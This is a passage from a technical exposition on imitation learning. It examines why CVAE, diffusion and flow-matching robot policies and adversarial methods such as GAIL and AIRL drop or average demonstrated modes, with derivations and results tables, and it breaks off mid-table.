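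### How the losses relate to likelihood

Researchers hoped these policies would cover every mode partly because the policies are flexible. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which popularized diffusion in robot control, notes that denoising can represent any normalizable distribution, including one with many modes. The training losses also resemble maximum likelihood, and therefore forward KL, which heavily penalizes a missing mode.

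For the CVAE, the link is a standard bound that holds for every action:

$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid z,s)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid a,s)\,\|\,p(z\mid s)\big).$$

The left side, averaged over the recordings, is the behavior cloning loss. Using other values of $\beta$ changes the assumption about the decoder. If the reconstruction error is the absolute difference between the demonstrated and decoded actions, dividing the loss by $\beta$ gives the same bound (up to a constant) for a decoder that adds random noise of width $\beta$ to its output. With a large $\beta$, the loss treats distant actions as noisy versions of a single action.

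The link is weaker for diffusion. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021) showed that the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood when the noise levels are weighted in one particular way. The formula above weights them all equally. For deterministic samplers, *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proved that fitting the usual prediction is not enough to maximize the likelihood. The paper's bound also includes errors in the prediction's derivatives.

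For flow matching, *Generative Modeling with Continuous Flows* (2026) has a guarantee in terms of Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_2\le e^{\Lambda}\sqrt{\text{loss above its minimum}} .$$

Here $\Lambda$ limits how sharply the velocity can change with position. Losing a small mode adds little to this distance. If a policy moves a 1% mode onto another mode 2 m away, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.2 m, but the forward KL can be arbitrarily large. *Flow Matching for Scalable Simulation-Based Inference* (2023) proves that a small velocity error does not in general bound forward KL, although it does under extra smoothness conditions. *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence* (2026) describes efficient control of KL in flow matching as still an open problem.

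### A strong latent penalty erases the modes

A CVAE can produce several modes only if its code carries information about which one the demonstrator chose. Datres and colleagues work out how much. If $M$ is the demonstrated mode, $K$ the number of modes, and $\rho$ the probability that the decoder misses the demonstrated mode, then in any one state

$$I(A;Z)\;\ge\;H(M)-H_b(\rho)-\rho\log(K-1),$$

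where $I(A;Z)$ is the information the code carries about the action and $H_b$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. Perfect recovery of 16 equally common modes requires $\log 16$, or 2.8 nats.

The KL term in the loss is at least as large as the information in the code that separates the modes, so training penalizes that information. A policy that does not use the code has a KL term of zero and some reconstruction error $C$. The best policy therefore has a loss of at most $C$, and its code carries at most $C/\beta$ of information. If $\beta$ exceeds $C$ divided by the information needed for the required accuracy, the best policy cannot reach that accuracy.

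In the obstacle example with the 60/39/1 split of drivers, the mode has an entropy of 0.72 nats, so reproducing every pass exactly has a loss of at least $0.72\beta$. If reconstruction error is the absolute error in meters, a decoder that ignores the code does best by always passing on the left, the median action. Its loss is 0.79, which is lower than $0.72\beta$ when $\beta$ is above 1.1. With squared error, a decoder that ignores the code would output the mean instead, as a Gaussian policy does. The same penalty can thus lead to mode dropping or mode averaging, depending on the reconstruction error.

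Datres and colleagues varied $\beta$ on two simulated navigation tasks. With two modes, keeping wrong-mode reconstructions to at most 10% theoretically requires $\beta$ below 1.25. In practice, 90% of paths succeeded at $\beta=0.1$, 17% at 0.31 and none at 0.62. With four modes, the theoretical limit was 0.365, but success fell from 94% at 0.01 to zero at 0.04. Staying below the limit therefore does not guarantee success. They also note that ACT, a widely used CVAE policy for two-armed robots, has a default $\beta$ of 10, and conclude that it is likely to produce a single mode. The right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reconstruction error, so the same value may give different results on another task.

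An alternative penalty compares the prior with the pooled codes of all demonstrations, rather than with each action's codes separately. This does not remove mode information from the codes, but the prior may then produce codes that the decoder never learned to turn into valid actions. In one such policy, 72% of codes from the encoder led to valid paths, compared with 57% of codes from the prior. For the ordinary CVAE, the figures were 65% and 61%.

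### Smooth samplers leave probability between the modes

With a deterministic sampler, the finished action is a function of the starting noise. Let $L$ be the most the action can move per unit change in the noise, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between any two modes. Noise vectors that lead to different modes must then be at least $\Delta/L$ apart. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so some draws fall between the regions that lead to different modes and produce actions outside every mode. Datres and colleagues call these in-between regions bridges.

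The obstacle is 1 m wide, so the policy's output has to change by 1 m to get from one safe side to the other. If $L$ is 1 m per unit of noise and the policy uses both sides equally often, it hits the obstacle in at least 38% of passes. With $L=10$ m, the minimum is 4%. At $L=1$ m, a policy can get below 38% only by favoring one side. If it passes on the right only 5% of the time, its collision rate can be as low as 21%, and if it always goes left, it can avoid collisions entirely.

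Datres and colleagues prove two general inequalities. If $N$ modes each receive more than a share $c$ of the probability, then

$$N\le 1+\frac{2\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,|\Phi^{-1}(c)|+1\big)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,c}\cdot\frac{L}{\Delta},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $c=1\%$, this is $1+545\,L/\Delta$, which rules out 16 modes only for extremely smooth samplers. The other inequality is more useful because it includes the probability $B$ that falls outside all modes:

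$$L\,B\ge (N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(c)\big),$$

with $\varphi$ the standard normal density. For 16 modes with more than 1% each and at most 1% outside, $L/\Delta$ has to be at least 20. A sampler that steep has a weak Wasserstein guarantee, since sharp changes in velocity enter that bound exponentially.

Their experiments used four navigation tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. The policy received one picture at the start and had to output the whole path, with no later corrections. A mode counted as covered if at least one successful path followed it. The table lists success first, then coverage.

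| Policy | Circle, 2 modes | Sequential, 4 modes | Corridor, 16 modes | Radial, 16 modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CVAE | 96% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 47% / 94% | 48% / 100% |
| Diffusion | 100% / 100% | 89% / 100% | 41% / 95% | 44% / 97% |
| Flow matching | 94% / 100% | 91% / 100% | 44% / 98% | 49% / 99% |

Regression produced an invalid average path on every task. The paper's text reports success rates of 0.37 to 0.52 across the generative policies on the 16-mode tasks, though the full results include one value of 0.34. The successful paths were spread almost evenly over the modes. This combination of broad coverage and frequent failure is what one expects of a mode-covering learner.

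To find the source of the failures, Datres and colleagues moved in small steps between noise vectors that led to different modes. Roughly half the intermediate points gave invalid paths on the 16-mode tasks, compared with almost none on the two easier tasks. The flow policy's measured steepness $L/\Delta$ was 2.6 on Radial and 1.7 on Corridor, both far below 20, compared with 7.9 and 17.7 on the easier tasks. The measurement gives only a lower bound on $L$, and there were only four tasks, but the results fit the theory.

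They also tested the policies on a real surgical robot with artificial bowel tissue. The robot had to avoid a delicate area but could grasp the tissue on either side of it, and the 90 demonstrations were split evenly between the sides. The regression policy steered into the delicate area in all 20 trials. A flow policy succeeded in 19 and used both sides equally. A CVAE that used both sides succeeded in 17, as did another latent-variable policy that had collapsed to one side. With 20 trials per policy, the difference between 17 and 19 means little. The collapsed policy lost half of the demonstrated behavior but avoided the averaging that made regression fail.

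### Collapse under a covering loss

*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports mode dropping in ordinary diffusion policies trained on exactly balanced data, although the problem is usually associated with adversarial methods such as GAIL. The main test was Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The block started 180° from its target orientation, so clockwise and counterclockwise turns were equally good. Every training batch paired each demonstration with its mirror image.

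Zhang and colleagues trained ten policies from different random seeds and ran each 50 times from the same start. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its preferred direction, and eight of the ten policies never went the other way. The preferred direction changed from seed to seed, so the geometry of the task did not explain the preference. Retraining such a policy on the same data may therefore reverse its preference. Because the modes were balanced, the test cannot show whether collapse would favor a larger mode.

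To test whether the sampler was at fault, they built a control. For a finite set of recorded actions, the ideal denoiser has an exact formula, which averages the actions, weighting each by how likely it is to have produced the noisy input. With this analytical denoiser, the same sampler, run for the same number of steps, produced both directions about equally often. From 256 starting noises, it reached 174 different demonstrated chunks, while the trained networks reached 2.6 on average. The analytical denoiser only replays recordings, so it would be useless on new states. But its results show that neither the sampler nor the minimum of the loss requires collapse, and that the trained networks had failed to reach that minimum.

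The proposed cause is the random pairing of actions with noise. Robot actions have few dimensions and their modes lie close together, so noisy inputs from both modes look alike over a wide range of noise levels. The network has to learn to switch sharply from predicting the average of the modes to predicting one of them. If the switch it learns is too weak, a small accidental bias from training can send nearly every sample to the same mode. Zhang and colleagues measured the sharpness of this switch by moving the noisy input from one mode's center toward the other's and recording how far the predicted clean action moved. At the noise level where the modes begin to separate, the prediction moved 4.29 units for the analytical denoiser and 0.24 for the trained denoisers.

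The fix changes only how noise is paired with actions. For each batch, the Hungarian algorithm matches the sampled noise vectors to the actions so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible. Similar actions then tend to get similar noise, so the starting noise carries information about the mode. The method doesn't require mode labels or the number of modes.

| Task | Largest mode, before | Largest mode, after | Task score, before | Task score, after |
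|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97.6% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack Blocks | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place Bread | 95.6% | 66.7% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Humanoid, fruit to plate | 100% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Humanoid, can to bin | 100% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

On Push-T, the predicted action moved 1.93 units after the repair, about 45% of the ideal. On two tasks with four modes, the repair also brought back a mode that the original policies never used. But in a task that required rotating an object to show its QR code, the recovered mode succeeded in only 40% of attempts, and overall success fell from 87% to 73%. Results also depended on when matching began. On Push-T, starting at the first epoch reduced the task score to 90%, while starting at epoch 100 instead of 50 left 77% of runs in the largest mode.

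The repair supports the explanation, because only the pairing changed, and the network's response grew with the balance, but it does not prove that pairing is the whole cause. Matched noise also violates the likelihood bounds' assumption that the noise is independent, so the evidence for the repaired policies' coverage comes from the experiment rather than from those bounds.

The flow and diffusion policies of Datres and colleagues kept both modes on comparable two-mode tasks. The two groups used different networks, samplers and tasks, and no experiment has yet isolated which of these differences matters. Both results are compatible with the smoothness argument. A response that is too flat can leave samples between the modes, and one that is also biased can send them all to one side.

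### What success on robot benchmarks can show

Diffusion and flow policies became popular partly because they beat regression on standard benchmarks, and researchers often attributed this to the policies' ability to represent several modes. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested that explanation on 28 benchmarks. They gave regression the same networks that flow policies use, with the noise input and the time set to zero. Flow policies then beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks. Those tasks required high precision, such as inserting a part, and were not the ones known for having several modes.

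In another test, they drew 64 actions from a flow policy at each step and executed their average. If the actions had belonged to separate modes, the average should have been a poor action somewhere between them. But the success rate fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on a kitchen task, and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a difficult insertion task.

They also replaced the human demonstrations of Tool-Hang with recordings of a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. Flow's lead over regression shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. Part of the original lead may therefore have come from multiple modes in the human data, though the new recordings also differed in other ways.

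The researchers found that performance depended on computing the action in more than one step, with noise and a training target at the intermediate step. They built a minimal policy with only these features. Its first step predicts the action from the observation, and its second step, trained on noisy actions, refines that prediction. The policy is deterministic when it acts, so it can never produce two modes from one observation, yet it roughly matched flow. Adding only noise to regression did not improve it, and adding only a second step made it worse. Flow and the two-step policy had no lower error than regression on held-out demonstrations. But when the researchers pushed the robot off the demonstrated path, both gave actions closer to what experts did in nearby states, for reasons that are still unknown.

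States with several modes may also be rare in the data. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes per state by finding similar states in other demonstrations and counting clusters among the actions that followed.

| Dataset | Modes per state, 10-step chunks | Modes per state, 30-step chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
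| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping (real robot) | 1.47 | 2.27 |

On BlockPush, regression completed an average of 1.99 of 2 goals, while a flow policy completed 0.47 at the end of training and 1.61 at its best checkpoint. Pan and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations are too sparse to conflict, because observations have so many dimensions that two people rarely face nearly the same one and act differently. A deterministic policy can then fit both people's actions by changing its output quickly as the observation changes. In the kitchen task, regression completed the subtasks in as many different orders as the flow policy did.

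The average number of modes per state can be close to one even when a few states involve an important choice. If 7% of states had two modes and the rest had one, the average would be 1.07. Jia and colleagues observe that tasks often need several modes only at a junction and are nearly deterministic elsewhere, and Datres and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates could reflect the same pattern.

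A policy with one mode doesn't show that its data had only one. Pan and colleagues sampled a flow policy repeatedly on Push-T where left and right were equivalent, and all the samples went to one side. This is evidence, as they argue, that the policy's success did not depend on several modes. But Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern after guaranteeing two balanced modes in training, so the missing mode could equally have been in Pan and colleagues' data and been lost by the policy. The test that averages 64 actions has the same ambiguity.

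Success rates cannot distinguish these cases, because a policy that has dropped a workable alternative scores just as well until something blocks the route it still uses. The collapsed Push-T policies still scored 95%. To measure coverage, a benchmark would have to sample many actions from one observation, label the mode of each, and count the samples that belong to no mode.

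## Reverse-KL and adversarial objectives

Behavior cloning and diffusion policies learn from what the demonstrators did. Reverse KL also requires a judgment on what the learner did, including actions that appear nowhere in the recordings. For state-action distributions, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_Q\|\rho_P)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_Q}\big[\log\rho_Q(s,a)-\log\rho_P(s,a)\big].$$

An engineer can get the pairs for this average by running the learner, but has no formula for either density. The recordings are only a sample from $\rho_P$, and $\rho_Q$ depends on how the environment responds. Adversarial imitation learning avoids needing these formulas by estimating only the ratio of the two densities.

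### A classifier supplies the density ratio

Suppose a classifier sees equal numbers of state-action pairs from the recordings and from the learner's runs. Its output $D(s,a)$ is the probability that a pair came from a demonstrator. The best possible classifier satisfies

$$D=\frac{\rho_P}{\rho_P+\rho_Q},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell=\log\frac{D}{1-D}=\log\frac{\rho_P}{\rho_Q}.$$

The classifier's logit $\ell$ is then the log density ratio, and reverse KL is minus the average of $\ell$ over the learner's behavior. In *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, Arenz and Neumann (2020) point out that estimating this ratio is easier than estimating the two densities. The densities determine the ratio but can't be recovered from it, so the classifier has less to learn.

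Ke and colleagues derive a training objective of this kind for any f-divergence. A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent lines:

$$f(u)=\sup_t\,\big(tu-f^*(t)\big),\qquad f^*(t)=\sup_u\,\big(ut-f(u)\big).$$

Setting $u=P(x)/Q(x)$ and choosing a separate slope $\phi(x)$ for each $x$ gives

$$D_f(P,Q)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\phi(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[f^*(\phi(x))\big].$$

Both averages can come from samples. The bound is exact when $\phi(x)=f'(P(x)/Q(x))$, the slope of the tangent at the true ratio.

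For reverse KL, $f(u)=-\log u$, $f^*(t)=-1-\log(-t)$, and the best slope is $-Q/P$. With $\phi=-e^{-V}$, the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\;\ge\;1-\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-V}\big]-\mathbb{E}_Q[V],$$

which is exact when $V=\log(P/Q)$. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the bound turns into the usual loss for a two-way classifier with its sign changed, plus a constant:

$$2\,\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)\;\ge\;\log 4+\mathbb{E}_P[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_Q[\log(1-D)].$$

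The learner therefore minimizes a lower bound. A small final value can mean that the learner resembles the demonstrators, or that the classifier is too weak to tell them apart. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse-KL version minimizes a lower bound on a lower bound, because the state-action divergence can itself be smaller than the trajectory divergence.

### One round of training

GAIL took its design from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce samples that a classifier cannot tell from real data. Ke and colleagues generalized it to other divergences under the name f-VIM. Each round has four steps:

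1. Run the current policy and record the pairs of state and action.
2. Take a gradient step on the classifier that raises the bound, using the demonstrations and the new runs.
3. Give each pair in the new runs the reward $f^*(\phi(s,a))$.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if high total reward tends to follow them.

The learner's behavior affects the bound only through $-\mathbb{E}_Q[f^*(\phi)]$. The learner therefore lowers the bound by raising the average of $f^*(\phi)$, so $f^*(\phi)$ serves as its reward. The learner usually cannot differentiate through the environment, so step 4 multiplies the gradient of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ at each time step by the sum of rewards from that time step onward.

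If the classifier is exact, a small policy step follows the gradient of the divergence, but a large step may not, because the reward is accurate only for the policy that produced the runs. Suppose demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and right equally often, and the learner goes left 60% of the time. Passing on the right then earns a higher reward, so a policy trained to completion on that reward would always go right, and after the next round it would always go left. GAIL therefore uses trust region policy optimization, which limits how far the policy moves in each round.

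### What each reward encourages

With the best slope, the reward for a pair with density ratio $u=e^\ell$ is $uf'(u)-f(u)$. For reverse KL, this is $\ell-1$, which differs only by a constant from the reward $\ell$ used in AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning). For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it is $\log(1+e^\ell)$, up to a constant and a factor of one half. *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (Wang, Merel and colleagues, 2017) gives this function as GAIL's reward, in the form $-\log(1-D)$, but Ghasemipour and colleagues give a different function, $\log D$. For forward KL, the formula gives $e^\ell$, whereas FAIRL, the forward-KL method proposed by Ghasemipour and colleagues, uses $-\ell e^\ell$.

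The table shows these rewards in the obstacle example, where the demonstrators go left 60% of the time, crash 1% and go right 39%. The learner currently follows the "spread" policy, going left 35% of the time, crashing 30% and going right 35%.

| Method | Reward | Left | Crash | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | $\ell$ | 0.54 | −3.40 | 0.11 |
| GAIL with $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
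| GAIL with $\log D$ | $-\log(1+e^{-\ell})$ | −0.46 | −3.43 | −0.64 |
| Forward KL from the bound | $e^{\ell}$ | 1.71 | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| FAIRL | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | −0.92 | 0.11 | −0.12 |

In a single decision, only the differences within a row matter. AIRL rewards behavior that the learner shows less often than the expert and penalizes behavior that it shows more often, without limit in either direction. GAIL with $-\log(1-D)$ also rewards underused behavior without limit, but its reward never falls below zero, so crashes that are very rare in the expert's behavior and crashes that never occur there receive almost the same reward. GAIL with $\log D$ has no limit on its penalty for behavior the expert never shows, but its reward for underused behavior can't exceed zero. AIRL's reward is the sum of the two GAIL rewards.

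The sign of the reward also matters if the learner can end a run early. An always-positive reward favors prolonging the run, and an always-negative one favors ending it. Two versions of GAIL whose rewards differ in sign could therefore behave differently for reasons unrelated to imitation.

Ghasemipour and colleagues justify FAIRL's reward by showing that its average over the learner's own behavior equals minus the forward KL. But a policy step with the classifier held fixed does not follow the forward-KL gradient. In the table, FAIRL gives its highest reward to crashing, which the learner already does thirty times as often as the demonstrators. Near a perfect match, the reward falls as the ratio of demonstrator to learner frequency rises, so a small step moves the learner away from the demonstrators. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that the reward favors state-action pairs the learner visits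 slightly more often than the demonstrators do, and interpret this as covering the demonstrators' behavior from the outside in.

The reward $e^\ell$ provides a training signal because a policy learns from differences between actions, and here $e^\ell$ is about fifty times higher for a left-hand pass than for a crash. The FAIRL paper rejected this reward, concluding that it contains no signal because its average under the current policy is always one. The average is one, but the differences between actions remain. FAIRL still imitated well in simulated running tasks, so something other than the forward-KL gradient must explain its success.

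### Ratios without a limit

The best slope for reverse KL, $-Q/P$, has no lower bound and becomes hugely negative where the learner does something that demonstrators almost never do. Ke and colleagues warn that a correct estimate may require exponentially many samples. A finite set of demonstrations can't show whether an action missing from it is rare or impossible.

The loss makes this worse because it averages $e^{-V}$ over the demonstrations. A demonstrated pair with $V=-10$ counts about 22,000 times as much as one with $V=0$. Arenz and Neumann note that an ordinary classifier's logit converges to the same log ratio, and the classifier's loss has no such exponential term. AIRL uses this kind of classifier, so in practice AIRL and GAIL can differ mainly in how they turn the classifier's output into a reward.

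Ghasemipour and colleagues also limited the logit to between −10 and 10 and penalized steep changes in the classifier. This stabilizes training but weakens the objective. Exact reverse KL is infinite if the learner ever takes an action that no demonstrator would. With the limit, such an action adds at most 10 nats to the objective, so taking it once in a thousand steps adds about 0.01 nats per step on average. The objective therefore discourages undemonstrated actions but doesn't strictly rule them out.

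If the demonstrators are available during training, the engineer can ask what they would do in the states the learner visits. The classifier then compares only the actions in each state, which Ke and colleagues expect to be much simpler. They prove a guarantee for one such method, but its error term grows with $1/c$, where $c$ is the smallest probability that the demonstrators give to any action in any state. If the demonstrators never take some action in some state, $c$ is zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

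Training can also stall, as Ke and colleagues found with both their reverse-KL method and GAIL in simulated control tasks. The reliable remedy was to mix in the true task reward with a weight of 0.2, but imitation learners normally don't have that reward.

### Reverse KL without an adversary

The reward goes out of date because it depends on the policy that produced the latest runs. Arenz and Neumann address this by adding a penalty for moving away from that policy. If $Q_0$ is its distribution, then

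$$-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log\frac{P}{Q_0}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_0)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log\frac{P}{Q_0}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\tau)\|Q_0(\tau)\big).$$

The inequality holds because a divergence between state-action distributions is never larger than the one between trajectories. The two sides are equal at $Q=Q_0$, so any policy that improves the right side also has a lower reverse KL than the old one. This removes the need for small steps but requires an exact density ratio. In the earlier example, where the learner goes left 60% of the time, the policy that optimizes the right side goes each way half the time, so the learner reaches its target in one round.

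AIRL has a similar penalty built in. Its logit includes the term $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which changes with the policy during the policy update. Arenz and Neumann conclude that AIRL is a non-adversarial method and converges even with large policy steps.

However, their formula averages the penalty over the steps of a run, whereas the inequality requires the sum. Suppose a driver chooses a side once at the start of a trip and each step has a 99% chance of being followed by another. Trips then average 100 steps, so the averaged penalty is 100 times too weak. The best policy under this penalty almost always goes right, which raises the reverse KL from 0.02 to 0.69. AIRL therefore still needs small steps or a stronger penalty.

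Kim, Jindal and colleagues, in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, avoid the classifier altogether. They first fit a density model to the demonstrated pairs and then use its logarithm as a fixed reward, based on the identity

$$-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\log P]+H(Q).$$

Without the entropy term $H(Q)$, the optimal policy would produce only the most likely behavior. The entropy of the visited state-action pairs has no simple formula, so Kim and colleagues maximize a lower bound that assumes a deterministic environment. They concede that this bound is looser than the classifier's, but their method is not adversarial, unlike GAIL, which trains a classifier against the policy.

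They also give the entropy terms adjustable weights. In the obstacle example, an entropy weight of one leads an unrestricted policy to copy the demonstrators' 60/1/39 split. With a weight of one half, the best policy is proportional to $P^2$ and goes left in 70% of passes, goes right in 30%, and crashes in 0.02%. The weight can thus make a learner favor the larger modes even if its policy class could have covered all of them.

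### Whether GAIL is mode-covering or mode-seeking

Ke and colleagues first group the Jensen-Shannon divergence with forward KL as mode-covering, but later place it between forward and reverse KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe it as more mode-seeking than behavior cloning's objective, which is consistent with that later placement. Wang and colleagues call GAIL "inherently mode-seeking".

Researchers cite the paper that introduced InfoGAIL, a variant of GAIL, as evidence of opposite failures in GAIL. Ke and colleagues credit it with showing that GAIL interpolates between modes, as behavioral cloning does. *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites it for GAIL's tendency to capture only some of the modes.

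The exact Jensen-Shannon divergence can favor either of two imperfect policies. One reproduces only some of the demonstrators' modes, which make up a share $p$ of their behavior, in the right proportions. The other covers every mode in the right proportions but puts a share $w$ of its probability on actions that no demonstrator takes. Because the divergence is symmetric in $P$ and $Q$, the two policies tie when $p=1-w$, and the covering policy has the lower divergence when $1-w>p$.

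With two equal modes, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is lower for a policy that covers both than for a policy that keeps only one, unless more than half of the covering policy's behavior falls outside the modes. With ten equal modes, that threshold rises to 90%. Whenever some of the covering policy's behavior falls outside the modes, reverse KL is lower for the single-mode policy and forward KL is lower for the covering policy. So the more varied the demonstrators are, the more bad behavior a covering policy can have before the Jensen-Shannon divergence favors a single mode.

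What GAIL actually minimizes depends on which reward it uses. The version with $-\log(1-D)$ follows the gradient of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Since $\log D$ is AIRL's reward minus that one, the other version follows the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)-2\,\mathrm{JS}(P,Q),$$

which is itself an f-divergence and has no upper limit on its penalty for invention. In the obstacle example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence slightly favored the spread policy over "commit left". The other divergence is 0.59 for spread and 0.17 for commit left, so it strongly favors commit left. Two engineers could both say they are using GAIL and, with the same classifier, train toward opposite policies.

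GAIL's full objective also includes a bonus for the policy's entropy. The spread policy has about one nat more entropy than commit left, so a bonus weight above 0.43 would make spread the better choice even in the $\log D$ version. Calling GAIL's objective inherently mode-seeking is therefore too strong.

### Modes lost during optimization

If the policy class contains the demonstrator mixture, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero only when the learner covers every mode. If the learner misses a mode, training has failed to minimize the divergence, and policy gradients make this failure likely.

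For a softmax policy that makes a single decision, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to an action's logit is

$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The factor $\pi(a)$ means that an action the learner has nearly abandoned gets almost no push, unless its reward is enormous. Suppose demonstrators go left 60% of the time and right 40%, and the learner now goes right only once in a thousand passes.

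| Training signal | Push toward the right |
|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.399 |
| Forward-KL reward $e^\ell$ | 0.399 |
| AIRL | 0.0065 |
| GAIL with $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.0055 |
| GAIL with $\log D$ | 0.0010 |

All five objectives push the learner in the correct direction. Cloning does so using recordings of right-hand passes, which are plentiful. The forward-KL reward gives the same push on average, but only through a reward of 400 that the learner collects once in a thousand passes. If a training round contains 100 passes, there is a 90% chance that none goes right, and then the learner gets no reward for the right-hand mode under any of these divergences. A learner can therefore lose a mode even under a mode-covering objective, because it has to find the mode by trial and error. Wang and colleagues describe policy gradients as mode-seeking.

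A classifier with limited inputs can also fail to detect a missing mode. If its inputs include the car's distance from the obstacle but not the side on which it passes, it can fail to distinguish a learner that always passes on the left from the expert. Engineers sometimes restrict the inputs on purpose. For a simulated humanoid, Wang and colleagues gave the classifier only some features of the body, mainly the positions of the ends of the limbs, to make training easier.

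Reusing old data can have the same effect. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that DAC, a popular successor to GAIL, trains its classifier on runs from all earlier policies. This reduces the interaction needed with the environment, but the classifier then compares the demonstrators with a mixture of past policies. If the demonstrators go both left and right, that mixture could match them even when the learner has switched from going right to always going left.

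Their alternative, AILBoost, keeps that mixture as the final result, giving each policy a weight and picking one at random at the start of each run. The classifier estimates the reverse KL of the weighted mixture, and each new policy reduces it by earning reward for behavior that the existing ones lack. If the existing policies all pass on the left, the reward strongly favors passing on the right. A set of policies with one mode each could therefore cover several modes, though each run would follow only one. However, Chang and colleagues designed the method to reuse data correctly, and diversity would be a side effect.

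Wang and colleagues give the most direct account of mode loss in GAIL. They trained 60 neural network policies to move a simulated two-legged walker at target speeds of −1, 0, 1 or 3 m/s, which produced a wide range of odd gaits, and recorded 20 ten-second runs from each policy. In videos, GAIL policies trained on these 1,200 recordings looked much less diverse than the demonstrators. The GAIL policies also failed to reproduce coherent runs and blended different behaviors.

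These results do not show that the divergence is the cause. Meshing is a different failure from mode dropping, and it could occur even if the state-action distributions matched perfectly, as in the two-obstacle road example. The loss of diversity could come from the divergence, the policy gradient or the classifier, and the experiment did not vary them separately. Diffusion policies can also collapse, even though their loss is closer to forward KL, so a missing mode is weak evidence about the objective.

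### Latent codes that name the mode

The usual fix is to condition the policy on the mode it should imitate. Wang and colleagues first train a variational autoencoder on the demonstrations, much like a CVAE policy but with one code $z$ for each whole run. In each round of adversarial training, they encode a demonstration and run the policy with the resulting code. The classifier also receives the code, so it evaluates whether the policy's behavior fits that demonstration.

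If the encoder is accurate, the objective becomes an average of separate matching problems:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{JS}\big(P(\cdot\mid z),\,Q(\cdot\mid z)\big)\big].$$

When the code reveals the mode, each $P(\cdot\mid z)$ has only one mode, so mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives lead to the same behavior. Conditioning on the code also increases the divergence for a learner that ignores it. If demonstrators go left 60% of the time and right 40%, a learner that always goes left has an ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.16. The average divergence conditioned on the code is 0.28, because the classifier can detect every left-hand pass paired with a right-hand code.

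Drawing codes from the demonstrations also sets how often the learner practices each mode, so it can't stop practicing right-hand passes just because left-hand passes are easier to improve. It still has to discover how to pass on the right when given a code for that mode. Wang and colleagues make this easier by starting from the decoder's action and using adversarial training to learn a correction. If one code represents several modes, the learner can still drop some of them.

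On the walker, the decoder alone imitated some runs but performed poorly overall. Wang and colleagues imitated 660 of the training runs and compared the average speed of each imitation with that of the original. Adversarial training made the speeds match much more closely, and the policy reproduced many different gaits.

The second test used a humanoid with 62 degrees of freedom and 250 recordings from six controllers, each with its own walking style. Before adversarial training, the decoder copied the styles fairly well but fell too often to be useful. Adversarial training greatly reduced the falls for these controllers and for a separate set of five. The policy could often switch styles mid-run when the researchers blended one code into another over 20 steps, although it had not been trained to do so.

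According to Vahabpour and colleagues, InfoGAIL draws a random code, gives it to the policy, and uses an additional network to predict the code from the resulting behavior. It has no encoder for the demonstrations. The objective rewards mutual information between code and behavior, so different codes lead to different behavior, but the differences aren't guaranteed to correspond to the demonstrators' modes. For example, two codes could make a driving policy pass on the same side at slightly different distances.

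Vahabpour and colleagues found that both methods separated modes poorly and proposed SOG, which has no encoder. For each recorded run, SOG tries many codes, finds the one with which the policy best predicts the recorded actions, and trains the policy to predict them better with that code. SOG-BC uses only this cloning loss, and SOG-GAIL adds GAIL's adversarial reward. The table gives average task rewards after pairing each code with a mode to maximize the total. A method that merges modes scores badly because each mode has its own reward.

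| Task | SOG-BC | SOG-GAIL | InfoGAIL | Wang and colleagues' method | Demonstrators |
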